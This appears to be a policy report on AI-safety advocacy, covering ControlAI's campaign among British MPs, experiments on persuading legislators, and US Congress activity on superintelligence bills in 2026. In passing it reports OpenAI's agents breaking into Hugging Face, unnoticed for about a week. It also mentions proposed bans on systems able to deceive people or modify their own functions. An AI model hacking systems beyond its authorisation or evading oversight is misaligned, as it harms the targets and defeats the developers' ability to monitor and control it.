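ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. It also didn't clearly need fewer people. The evaluators estimate that it had about three staff working on Parliament, compared with one or two at Zero Hour and three to five at the People's Pledge. They also measure its pace from December 2024, although García Martínez dates her first briefings to September.

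ControlAI had the hardest subject to introduce. Most MPs already had a view on Europe and the climate, but when the briefings began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. The evaluators also set a demanding standard by comparing ControlAI with well-known and fairly successful campaigns. It recruited MPs as quickly as an established climate campaign, which is a good result for an organisation that first had to explain what superintelligence was.

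The other five campaigns are less useful comparisons. One collected pledges of support for Palestinians from local councillors, and another, run by Greenpeace, collected pledges from voters. The Conservative Environment Network does show how quickly such support can disappear. It had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

Counting signatures also leaves out what the signatories go on to do. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005, got MPs to sign a motion, a weaker commitment than backing ControlAI's statement. But about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the campaign, and the government had a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the launch. The bill became law in 2008. ControlAI's public support includes about 50,000 British subscribers to its mailing list, who have sent more than 10,000 emails. The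 evaluators estimate that these emails alone produced only five to ten of the 125 supporters.

### From signatures to a bill

Some supporters did more than sign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened one by asking how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the other by asking about an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Neither debate ended in a vote. Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that every government should be able to agree on a ban.

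ControlAI isn't responsible for all the activity. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, a separate campaign group, for their help (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or large numbers of lives. Attaching the proposal to a government bill was shrewd, because the government wanted the bill to pass and would have to find time for it.

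Members of the Lords later proposed similar powers, and in September the government rejected them. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because blocking a system there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. This is true of a model running in an American data centre, but it is a weaker objection to a switch for British data centres, which a dangerous system might also be using.

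On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to seriously damage national security because it can evade, displace or subvert the responsible human authorities. This definition avoids arguments about how intelligent a machine has to be, but a developer may not know whether a system meets it until the system exists. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build superintelligence.

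The government refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI the same day, though it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. They asked him to back Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). A prime minister reads letters from people this senior, but the government did not change its position on the bill.

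ControlAI already had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so fewer people seem to have backed the ban than the milder statement. Some supporters may not have had a chance to sign the letter, and others may have wanted regulation but not a ban.

### Who controls the timetable

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November. It was a private member's bill, one introduced by an MP outside the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. Government business takes priority at most sittings, and private members' bills share 13 Fridays in a normal session.

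On those Fridays MPs take the bills in order. Opponents can keep talking until time runs out unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. In the last few minutes of the sitting, a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and one MP can stop any of them from advancing that day by shouting "Object".

UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists four other private members' bills at the top of the list for 13 November. The first, on housing and second homes, stalled, and its sponsor said that ministers had blocked it (ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading*, 2026). It is unclear whether MPs reached Sobel's bill. Even if they had, and all of the 47 or so MPs who supported ControlAI in May had stayed in London that Friday, they would have been fewer than half the number needed to force a vote.

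More support might not have saved it. Zero Hour's bill has had the backing of 192 MPs since 2020, four times as many as ControlAI's statement has. But on 11 July 2025 somebody called "Object", and its debate moved to 29 May 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The 326 votes in the earlier calculation are therefore a poor guide to what a bill needs. The governing party is the only veto player, so if its leaders want a law on AI, its whips, who organise its votes, will secure most of the 326. Without the leaders' support, a bill may never reach a vote.

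Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government post, can put pressure on a prime minister, particularly one from their own party. In October 2011, seven months after the People's Pledge began, 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders and voted for a referendum on EU membership. They lost heavily, but fifteen months later David Cameron, who was also worried about losing voters to the anti-EU party UKIP, promised a referendum. This kind of influence requires many supporters in the governing party who are willing to rebel. ControlAI's support is spread across the parties, which protects it from looking partisan but makes it less of a threat to any one leader.

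### Access to ministers

AI companies direct much of their lobbying at ministers, who control the parliamentary timetable. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI in official records from October 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister across all departments, and none at this one. Google and its AI company DeepMind alone had 37 meetings at the department, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry.

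The real imbalance could be larger, because these records leave out special advisers and informal contact. But a minister may meet a company about a new data centre without discussing safety rules, and talking to businesses is part of a minister's job. The figures also don't show who persuaded whom, but they suggest that a company with a complaint about a proposed rule could raise it with a minister within days, while ControlAI would have to ask a backbencher to pass on its reply.

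Alfour's thesis fits these ministers less well than it fits backbenchers. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in a speech in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs. In December a junior minister in the same department wrote that the government must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both had heard the case and accepted much of it, but the government still introduced no law on superintelligence. It was also trying to attract AI investment and doubted that Britain could do much alone.

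By May 2026 ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, though this was before Burnham became prime minister. A single reshuffle can undo the work of an advocate who concentrates on current ministers, which is a reason to brief backbenchers who may replace them. But even briefing all 650 MPs in 2024 would not have reached Burnham, who was mayor of Greater Manchester and not an MP when García Martínez gave her first briefings.

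### Burnham changes his emphasis

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the "Manchester Compact" he wants, under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report incidents quickly, and independent experts check how developers manage the risks.

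Burnham drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, set up under Rishi Sunak in 2023. The institute stressed the uncertainty but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Two days earlier, Burnham had also questioned Amodei and Hassabis about the pace of progress. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced services offline at the ministry that pays benefits. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

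The announcement did not mention Sobel's bill or a ban on superintelligence. The government said it would pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it did not offer a power to shut down AI systems. The only change it offered was a review of whether the new rules should cover government services.

Burnham adopted a version of one request in the September letter when he used the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI. The letter may have helped, especially as some signatories had sat in Cabinet and knew how to frame a request that a prime minister could accept. But a leader who wants a global agreement would naturally think of the G20 in the year he chairs it, and Burnham credited other people with changing his view of the danger. He said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July. The Hugging Face break-in became public that month, so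 he might have heard much more about AI that autumn even if ControlAI had never briefed anyone.

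## Randomised experiments on informing legislators

One in three of the parliamentarians ControlAI first briefed later supported its campaign, but some might have done so without a briefing, and the friendlier ones were more likely to accept a meeting. A randomised experiment deals with both problems. Researchers draw lots to decide which legislators to offer a briefing, so those chosen and those not chosen should be alike on average in party, interest in the subject and everything else. If the chosen group later gives more support, by a margin too large to be luck, the briefing caused it. Researchers have to keep legislators who decline the briefing in the chosen group, since dropping them would leave only the friendlier ones to compare with everyone else.

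Most of these experiments measure actions that fall far short of passing a law. A legislator can open an email without granting a meeting, or add their name as a supporter (co-sponsor) of a bill that never comes to a vote.

### Attention and access

The experiment closest to the subject of AI risk took place in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar. Some offices got a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others got neutral facts about AI, and a control group got only a description of the think tank. Each of the three emails had two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

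The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control email, facts raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, but the gap between the two is too small to say that stories worked better. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 64 would have responded to the facts and 67 to the stories.

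The ethical version did as well as the economic one, whichever party the legislator belonged to. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, add that offices in states without any AI legislation responded more, which suggests a message does best where the subject is new. But legislatures with more staff and money also responded more, so the ones with the least information were hard to reach. Clicks and webinar registrations also don't measure readers' opinions, since an aide who opposes AI rules might register too.

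Stories may have a clearer advantage on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 messages. But the recipients were politicians the researchers had already identified as champions of the issue, and few legislators champion preventing loss of control over AI.

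There is otherwise little research on officials and AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 and identifies only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI, a survey of 690 local officials. These surveys can show what officials believe but not whether a briefing would change their beliefs.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of these members had given money to political campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this only to a random selection of the offices. Senior people in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the other offices.

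This result is only about access, and the donors may not have changed anyone's mind. An advocate without donors is still at a disadvantage, because they are more likely to meet with a junior aide.

### Public support for a bill

State legislators are easier to meet. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment that gave legislators research on bills already before them. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer recalls working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each one on four bills picked at random from a set of 16. This let him compare the bills a legislator had been briefed on with the bills the same legislator had not.

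*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found that briefing a legislator raised the chance that they would co-sponsor a bill by about five percentage points, or about one additional co-sponsor for every 20 briefings. Few legislators co-sponsored any given bill, so this was a relative increase of about 60%. The bills were meant to help veterans, a popular cause in both parties.

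Camp and colleagues then tried the same thing with lobbyists. The first of their four experiments, in 2016, covered 81 of the 99 members of the lower house in the legislature where Zelizer had worked. A disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed one randomly chosen group, and a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff gave another group the same information. The veteran knew the legislature well from having been an intern there, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list, but he had no detectable effect on their support. The staffer raised support by about four points.

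The obvious explanation is that legislators trust their own staff more than someone with a cause. AI safety advocates would be in the veteran's position, however friendly their meetings. But the gap between the two messengers is less certain than it looks. In the raw figures the staffer's effect was over ten points, and it shrank to four once the researchers allowed for the fact that two popular bills had happened to fall to him more often. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, gives estimates from 992 observations of a staffer and an advocate:

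staffer: 4.4 points, standard error 3.7

advocate: 0.7 points, standard error 3.6.

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and the true value is usually within about two standard errors of the estimate. The staffer's effect could therefore be anywhere from −3 to 12 points, and the advocate's from −6 to 8. These ranges overlap too much to tell whether the staffer or the advocate was more persuasive. The five-point effect from the previous year is better evidence that briefings from staff work.

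The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a well-paid, full-time legislature. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist asked roughly 200 legislators to tweet their support for education funding, and also sent a random selection of them a one-page research report. The report made no difference. Legislators who got it in neither year supported the funding 2.4% of the time, those who got it in one year 3.2%, and those who got it in both years 1.2%. These two experiments tested the effect of the report, not of lobbying, because the control group also heard from the lobbyist. In the last experiment, the head of a trade association wrote only to the treatment group, and nobody in either group tweeted.

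Lobbyists may do better in more sociable surroundings. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbyists spoke to legislators' aides about a line in an education budget. The legislators' public support rose by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist made the case over dinner rather than at the capitol. Dinner gives an advocate more time with a gatekeeper than most offices would allow, though education spending is an appealing cause to be asked to support.

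### How support spreads between colleagues

Legislators vote on far more bills than they can study, so they have good reason to take cues from colleagues. This influence is hard to measure because legislators may choose the company of colleagues who already agree with them. In the Southern legislature Zelizer studied, most members shared a suite with one or two others, usually friends from the same party. Reports were assigned to members at random, so he could check whether recipients' officemates began to support the same bill.

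Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, estimates that for every ten legislators convinced by a policy report, about eight officemates followed. He delivered the reports between the fifth and eighth weeks of a session of about fourteen weeks. The reports' effect on their recipients began to appear in the eighth or ninth week, but officemates did not start to follow until the tenth or twelfth. An advocate who starts just before a vote may therefore miss most of the benefit.

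The finding rests on two experiments with over 2,000 observations in total. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer also reports that, on average, cues added to what legislators learned from other experts in the legislature instead of replacing it. So a legislator who has had a briefing can still be influenced by a colleague who had one too.

Take the federal bill from the first part of this report, which has 235 supporters in Congress and needs 43 more. The other 300 members are undecided or opposed. Suppose advocates brief all 300, each briefing raises support by five points, and each convinced member brings along 0.8 of a colleague:

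300 × 0.05 = 15 members convinced directly

15 × 0.8 = 12 who follow them

15 + 12 = 27 new supporters.

The bill is still 16 votes short. Zelizer thinks that the followers might influence others in turn, but he did not measure this. If every new supporter brought along another 0.8, the total would be

15 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 15 × 5 = 75.

That is more than enough, provided they are spread across both chambers. The strategy of convincing a few people and letting them convince the rest depends heavily on how far persuasion spreads from person to person, and the experiments followed it for only one step. Cue-taking also multiplies whatever the briefings achieve, so it adds nothing if they convince nobody.

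Officemates who choose each other are unusually likely to influence one another. Members of Congress mostly have separate offices, and *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (Fong, 2020) mentions polarisation and declining social contact as reasons to question how much legislators still influence each other. Friends in the same party can spread an argument within it quite well. But a Senate bill that needs 60 votes will usually need someone trusted in each party, so ten convinced Democrats may help less than five Democrats and five Republicans.

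### Votes and adopted policies

The best-known experiment on legislators' votes tested the effect of telling them what their constituents thought, rather than giving them expert advice. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about an upcoming vote in the state legislature. They then sent a random selection of legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

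Other experiments suggest that legislators listen to voters more than to interest groups. Camp and colleagues cite one by Alan Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. An advocate can use this without running a public campaign, by polling a legislator's district and bringing the results to the meeting. This only helps if the voters agree with the advocate. A poll showing that a district is indifferent to AI would give its representative a good reason to focus on other issues.

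*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports two experiments, covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, that followed information through to the adoption of a policy. In the larger one, the researchers took 1,818 mayors who were going to a convention in Brasília and invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session. A presenter explained studies showing that reminder letters from the authorities make people more likely to pay their taxes. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came.

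The researchers contacted local officials 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised that share by ten percentage points. Averaged over everyone invited, including the majority who didn't attend, the effect was about four points (0.379 × 10), close to what Zelizer found for co-sponsorship. That is about 33 more municipalities with the policy, a large effect for a short talk.

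Hjort and colleagues considered whether the session had merely reminded mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem. Such a reminder might also have led mayors to try other remedies, but they did not respond to the session by offering financial incentives for paying. The mayors and their tax officials had also changed their beliefs about reminder letters. The experiment can't rule out that a recommendation from a trusted organisation would have worked as well without any studies behind it.

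In the smaller experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in return for the results of a real study, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. On average, the officials moved their estimates towards the study's findings, and moved them further when the study was larger, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

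The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found less open-minded behaviour in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, which reports experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Policymakers there changed their minds more in response to results that were better than they expected than to results that were worse, and they gave too little weight to the results' uncertainty. The Brazilian officials showed no such preference for good news, although they too gave sample size less weight than statistical theory recommends. Both studies tested responses to news about how well an aid or education programme worked, so neither shows how an official would respond to a warning about extinction.

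| Outcome | Experiment | What people received | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Schiff and Schiff | Facts or a story about AI | 28% or 34% more engagement |
| Access | Kalla and Broockman | A meeting request that mentioned donations | Senior people available three to four times as often |
| Co-sponsorship | Zelizer | A briefing on behalf of a caucus | About 5 points more support |
| Co-sponsorship | Camp and colleagues | A briefing from an advocate | None detected |
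| Vote | Butler and Nickerson | A poll of the legislator's district | More votes in line with the district |
| Adopted policy | Hjort and colleagues | A session on reminder letters | 10 points more adoption among mayors who attended |

The experiment that got furthest, to the adoption of a policy, involved Brazilian mayors, who could decide alone. A mayor who likes an idea can order the finance department to start sending letters, whereas a convinced state legislator has one vote and still needs a majority of colleagues, time on the floor and a governor's signature. The Brazilian result is therefore more encouraging for someone who wants to persuade a minister or a chief executive than for someone with a bill before Congress, although the mayors had much less to lose than a minister or chief executive would.

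### Why a costly rule may be different

The researchers in Brazil chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap and easy. The letters bring in revenue, and no company has a reason to object. Many mayors probably weren't using them mainly because they didn't know about them, so information was enough. But a legislator deciding whether to make frontier developers test their models before release may accept the danger and still worry about jobs, a party leader or a well-funded opponent at the next election.

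Suppose a briefing convinces 30 out of 100 legislators that a measure is a good idea. All 30 may sign in support if they expect no trouble for it, but only six will if the other 24 expect trouble from a company or their own party. The briefing was equally persuasive in both cases, but in an experiment that counted signatures, it would appear five times as effective in the first.

Companies can also lobby against what advocates propose. Camp and colleagues know of no lobbying on the veterans' bills outside their experiment, so the legislators heard only one side. An AI company can send its own expert the week after an advocate's briefing, and the legislator may have nobody on staff who can judge between them. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says Congress is short of technical talent, especially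 on the right. Cue-taking can also help a bill's opponents, because if a company turns ten legislators against the bill, their officemates may follow.

AI also drew less attention when Schiff and Schiff sent their emails. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) traces how state AI policy, which at first seemed bipartisan, became contested. In 2026, according to Transformer, legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI. An email about AI now has far more competition, and many of its readers will already have a position.

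Legislators can be persuaded to support a measure that has opponents. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009) found that emails from a campaign's supporters made New Hampshire legislators more likely to vote for smoke-free workplaces, which many businesses disliked. Business groups also opposed one of the veterans' bills, on time off for Veterans Day. The argument about superintelligence might move legislators more than the one-page report did, because it is new to many of them and a budget line for colleges is not.

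A group like ControlAI could test whether its briefings change what legislators do. It can't brief everyone at once, so it could choose at random which legislators to invite first, then compare their speeches and signatures with those of the rest before inviting them too. This would take little more than the patience to leave a few promising legislators until later.

It would be harder to run these experiments on legislative leaders. When Camp and colleagues randomised which legislators the college's lobbyist would contact, he excluded a few party leaders because he needed to lobby all of them. The experiment with the trade association also left out leaders and the heads of important committees. Both experiments took place after others had drafted the proposals, but lobbyists may have more influence while a bill is still being written. The null results therefore come from ordinary members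 at a late stage.

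## The US Congress: three years of briefings and one week in September 2026

In 2023 Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with people who work for members of Congress. Advocates have to learn the ranks in an office, because a staffer's rank affects whether an argument reaches the member. In a typical House office, legislative assistants each follow several subjects, a legislative director oversees them and a chief of staff runs the office. Someone who asks to talk about AI usually meets the assistant who covers technology, and the argument may then have to pass the director and the chief of staff before it reaches the member. If the director and the chief of staff each passed on half of what they heard, 60 meetings would reach about 15 members.

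Few people do this work full time. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that lobbied Congress directly for binding rules on advanced AI, searched public websites and LinkedIn profiles for people working on AI governance in the United States. It found the equivalent of about 56 full-time advocates and 203 researchers. The count left out the centre's own ten staff, who expected to lose their jobs because most of the large AI safety funders had declined to fund it. The centre therefore had an interest in showing that advocacy was underfunded, but even twice as many advocates would be a small number.

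If 56 advocates divided the 535 members of Congress among themselves, each would have nearly ten offices. They could visit that many repeatedly, but they also have to cover committees, federal agencies and the White House. Industry has far more lobbyists. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted about 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023. That is roughly 60 for every advocate in the later count, though the ratio exaggerates the imbalance because many of them raised AI only in passing, on behalf of a bank or a university. OpenAI increased its reported lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

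According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, OpenAI and other AI companies have publicly welcomed sensible rules but at times privately warned against steps they consider too burdensome. The companies do not lobby as a bloc, and Anthropic often asks for stricter rules than the rest.

ControlAI, the group behind the British campaign, has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. It does not give separate figures for members and staff, and briefing 100 junior aides would be a much smaller achievement than briefing 100 members. It asks Congress to support a global ban on developing superintelligence, which is harder to agree to than the statement it first took to British MPs. As in Britain, it backs up its meetings with public pressure. It has helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials, or about 365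 per member of Congress if each message had gone to a single member.

By the spring of 2026, members of both parties were worried about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put common-sense guardrails in place. But the members also raised chatbots handling government data, fake pornography, energy use and the war with Iran, and nobody present had to rank these concerns against the risk of catastrophe. The Republican who opened the meeting asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

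### Bills and alliances before the shock

Congress had been preparing to legislate on AI for some time. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had set up a bipartisan task force, which gave them its recommendations in December 2024 (Hakeem Jeffries's office's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024)). Jeffries later created a separate commission of House Democrats. Zoe Lofgren's office complained in the announcement of the commission that House Republicans had been largely absent from the subject.

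By June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a national framework for AI. The three co-chairs of the House AI Commission rejected it on 4 June, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (Ted Lieu's office, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). Lieu, one of the three, welcomed the effort but objected that the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years. He wanted a much stronger federal standard in return (Ted Lieu's office).

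This dispute was already under way in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws (letter from Matsui's office, 2025). Many Democrats and AI safety advocates are reluctant to give up existing state laws for a federal one that might be weak. A briefing on the danger of superintelligence does not settle the dispute, because two members who both fear superintelligence can disagree about whether California should keep its own rules.

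In late July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Altman for a briefing on 3 August (The Next Web). A week later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 18 members in asking Johnson for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar's office, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave members a concrete incident to ask about.

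### From Coxon's warning to the recess

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon warned on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He had just left Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares, and had worked at OpenAI before that. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by Friday, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

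Members of Congress called for very different things. On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new federal regulator, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted urgent talks with China. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, invited colleagues to a private briefing the following week.

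In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was also working with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, on a bill to make developers test models with government experts. It would cover nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible. Gold (2026) reported on Thursday, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a bill as early as the next week.

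On Friday 11 September, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, began circulating a letter asking Johnson to bring the House back immediately and keep it in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". Trahan, Lieu and George Whitesides of California signed first. The letter pointed to existing bills, including the Kill Switch Act and Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act (Solender (2026), in *Scoop*). House leaders had already cancelled two weeks of work in late September so members could campaign, according to NBC Palm Springs' *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026). The House would sit for four days the following week and then leave until 9 November.

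Amodei published his essay on Saturday. On Sunday Johnson refused an emergency session, telling CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted Congress to meet with the heads of AI companies instead (The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). When Congress returned on Monday, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

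Johnson repeated his refusal on Tuesday. He said that the companies could "self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Several senators said their party's lunch that day hardly touched on AI regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The activity peaked on Wednesday 16 September. By then Liccardo's letter had 107 signatures, all from House Democrats (Stan 2026, *Action, not vacation*). In a separate letter, ten members from both parties, led by the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They argued that Congress could not rely on companies' own tests and voluntary reports, because OpenAI had taken about a week to notice that its models had hacked Hugging Face (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition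 calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*).

Sanders had arranged his briefing for the same day. It gave senators an hour with Hinton, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody from a frontier developer was due to speak (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The briefing was direct persuasion, but Sanders sent the invitation the day after Coxon's post, and the public alarm gave senators a reason to attend a private meeting.

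Johnson cancelled Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early. On 23 September, with the House gone, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. The ban would extend to systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons, deceiving people or modifying their own functions. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group worried about the same danger, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach" (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).

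| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require a way to shut down powerful models; let Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| Kennedy's bill | John Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that companies control |
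| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Klobuchar's bill, text unpublished | Klobuchar (D), with Cruz and John Thune (R) | Require tests with government experts |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until safety rules exist |

### Who could have forced a vote

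House Speaker Johnson could prevent a vote on his own because he controls the floor. Two bipartisan bills were ready, and he scheduled neither. He did plan a vote that week on a bill to stop data centres from raising household energy costs, so the House had time for at least one AI-related measure.

His opponents could bypass him and force a vote with a discharge petition, but only after a bill has spent 30 legislative days (days the House is in session) in committee. After collecting 218 signatures, they must wait another seven legislative days. The House had only four left before the election, so even 218 members could not have forced a vote on the Kill Switch Act in time.

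With more time, supporters might have found enough votes. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024. Five Republicans had called for a special session, sponsored one of the two bills or signed Beyer's letter: Luna, Moran, Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

215 + 5 = 220, two more than a petition needs.

This count is generous, because only half of the Democrats had signed Liccardo's letter, which did not commit them to a particular bill. Moran had also called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", which suggests he was unlikely to defy his Speaker weeks before an election. One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong.

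The obstacle in the Senate was instead that Klobuchar's bill had no finished text with enough support. Thune, the majority leader, was working on the bill himself and thought it the right approach. Maria Cantwell, the most senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch bill and opposed overriding state laws in return for a weak federal standard. Cruz said the question was whether he could get the parties to agree, and John Barrasso, the Republican whip, did not expect a vote.

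Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent. This allows a bill to pass without a roll-call vote or the need to find 60 votes, but any one senator can block it by objecting. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably until January, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

Even if both chambers had passed a bill, Trump opposed restrictions on AI companies and could have vetoed it. The advocates therefore had to persuade the Speaker of the House, finish negotiating a deal in the Senate and, if Trump vetoed the bill, find 79 more legislators to override him.

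### The session after the election

Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jeffries expects to become Speaker in January. Until then, the old Congress remains in session and Johnson controls the House floor.

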